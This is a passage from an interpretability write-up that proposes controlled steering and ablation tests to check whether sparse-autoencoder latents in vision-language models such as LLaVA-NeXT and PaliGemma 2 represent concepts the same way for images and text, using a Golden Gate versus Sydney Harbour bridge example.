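The colour experiment is harder to reconcile with the failed exchange of components, because adding a "red" direction from text to image tokens in a middle layer changed the model's answer. The two results could both hold if the model needs different components to find red in a picture and in a sentence, but its later layers use the same direction for both. The failed exchange involved the components that produce a direction, and steering bypasses them.

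If the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on the question or the last token after the model has processed a photograph, it is fairly plausible that it plays the same role for pictures as for words. Activity only on the image patches is much weaker evidence. *Line of Sight* suggests that LLaVA-NeXT may have largely finished using its image tokens by the later layers, so a latent that becomes active on them only in those layers might have little effect on the answer.

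### Ruling out a push towards a word

A better test would change which bridge the model represents, then ask questions whose answers have no word in common. Suppose a model has one latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937, and another for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932. Researchers could give the model either the Golden Gate Bridge's name or a photograph of it, set that bridge's latent to zero, and raise the Sydney latent to the strength it normally has for the same kind of input. They would make both changes on the name's tokens or the image patches, well before the answer.

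| Does the answer change? | Same role for both | Only pushes towards "Sydney" | Used only for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, given the name | yes | yes | yes |
| City, given the photograph | yes | yes | no |
| Opening year, given the name | yes | no | yes |
| Opening year, given the photograph | yes | no | no |
| Number of boats in the photograph | no | no | no |

If researchers ask only about the city, they can't tell whether the direction represents a concept or just makes the model more likely to say "Sydney". Asking about the opening year can distinguish the two, because a direction that only promotes the word "Sydney" shouldn't make 1932 more likely relative to 1937. The question about boats tests whether the change has damaged the model's vision in general. Researchers should also repeat the test with random directions of the same length and with a direction chosen only because it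 promotes the word "Sydney".

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, show how much such controls matter. They removed latents related to spatial relations from PaliGemma 2, one at a time. When they selected latents only for being more active on spatial questions, accuracy fell by 15.1 points on spatial questions and 25.9 points on general questions about pictures, so the latents evidently mattered to much more than spatial relations. Removing random latents had almost no effect. With stricter selection, including a check that latents stayed active after neutral wording replaced the spatial question, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 points on general ones.

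These ablations show that PaliGemma 2 relies on the selected latents to answer questions about pictures. They don't compare this with the latents' role in text-only questions, and the researchers chose latents whose directions had changed a lot since the original language model. A direction's role can also change during training. Removing ten of these directions lowered spatial accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, but by 12.3 points after further training on instructions. In the earlier version, removing two of them slightly improved accuracy.

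The bridge test needs one more comparison, because a photograph contains many clues to which bridge it shows. If changing two latents doesn't affect the answer, the model may still be recognising the Golden Gate Bridge from the other activations. Researchers can measure the largest possible effect by replacing all the activations on the image patches with those from a photograph of the Sydney bridge, and doing the same for the names. Suppose, with invented figures, that this full swap changes the model's answer for the opening year in 90 per cent of text runs and 80 per cent of image runs, while changing only the two latents does so in 60 and 8 per cent. The latents would then account for about two thirds of the possible effect in text but only a tenth in pictures, even if they responded equally strongly to both.
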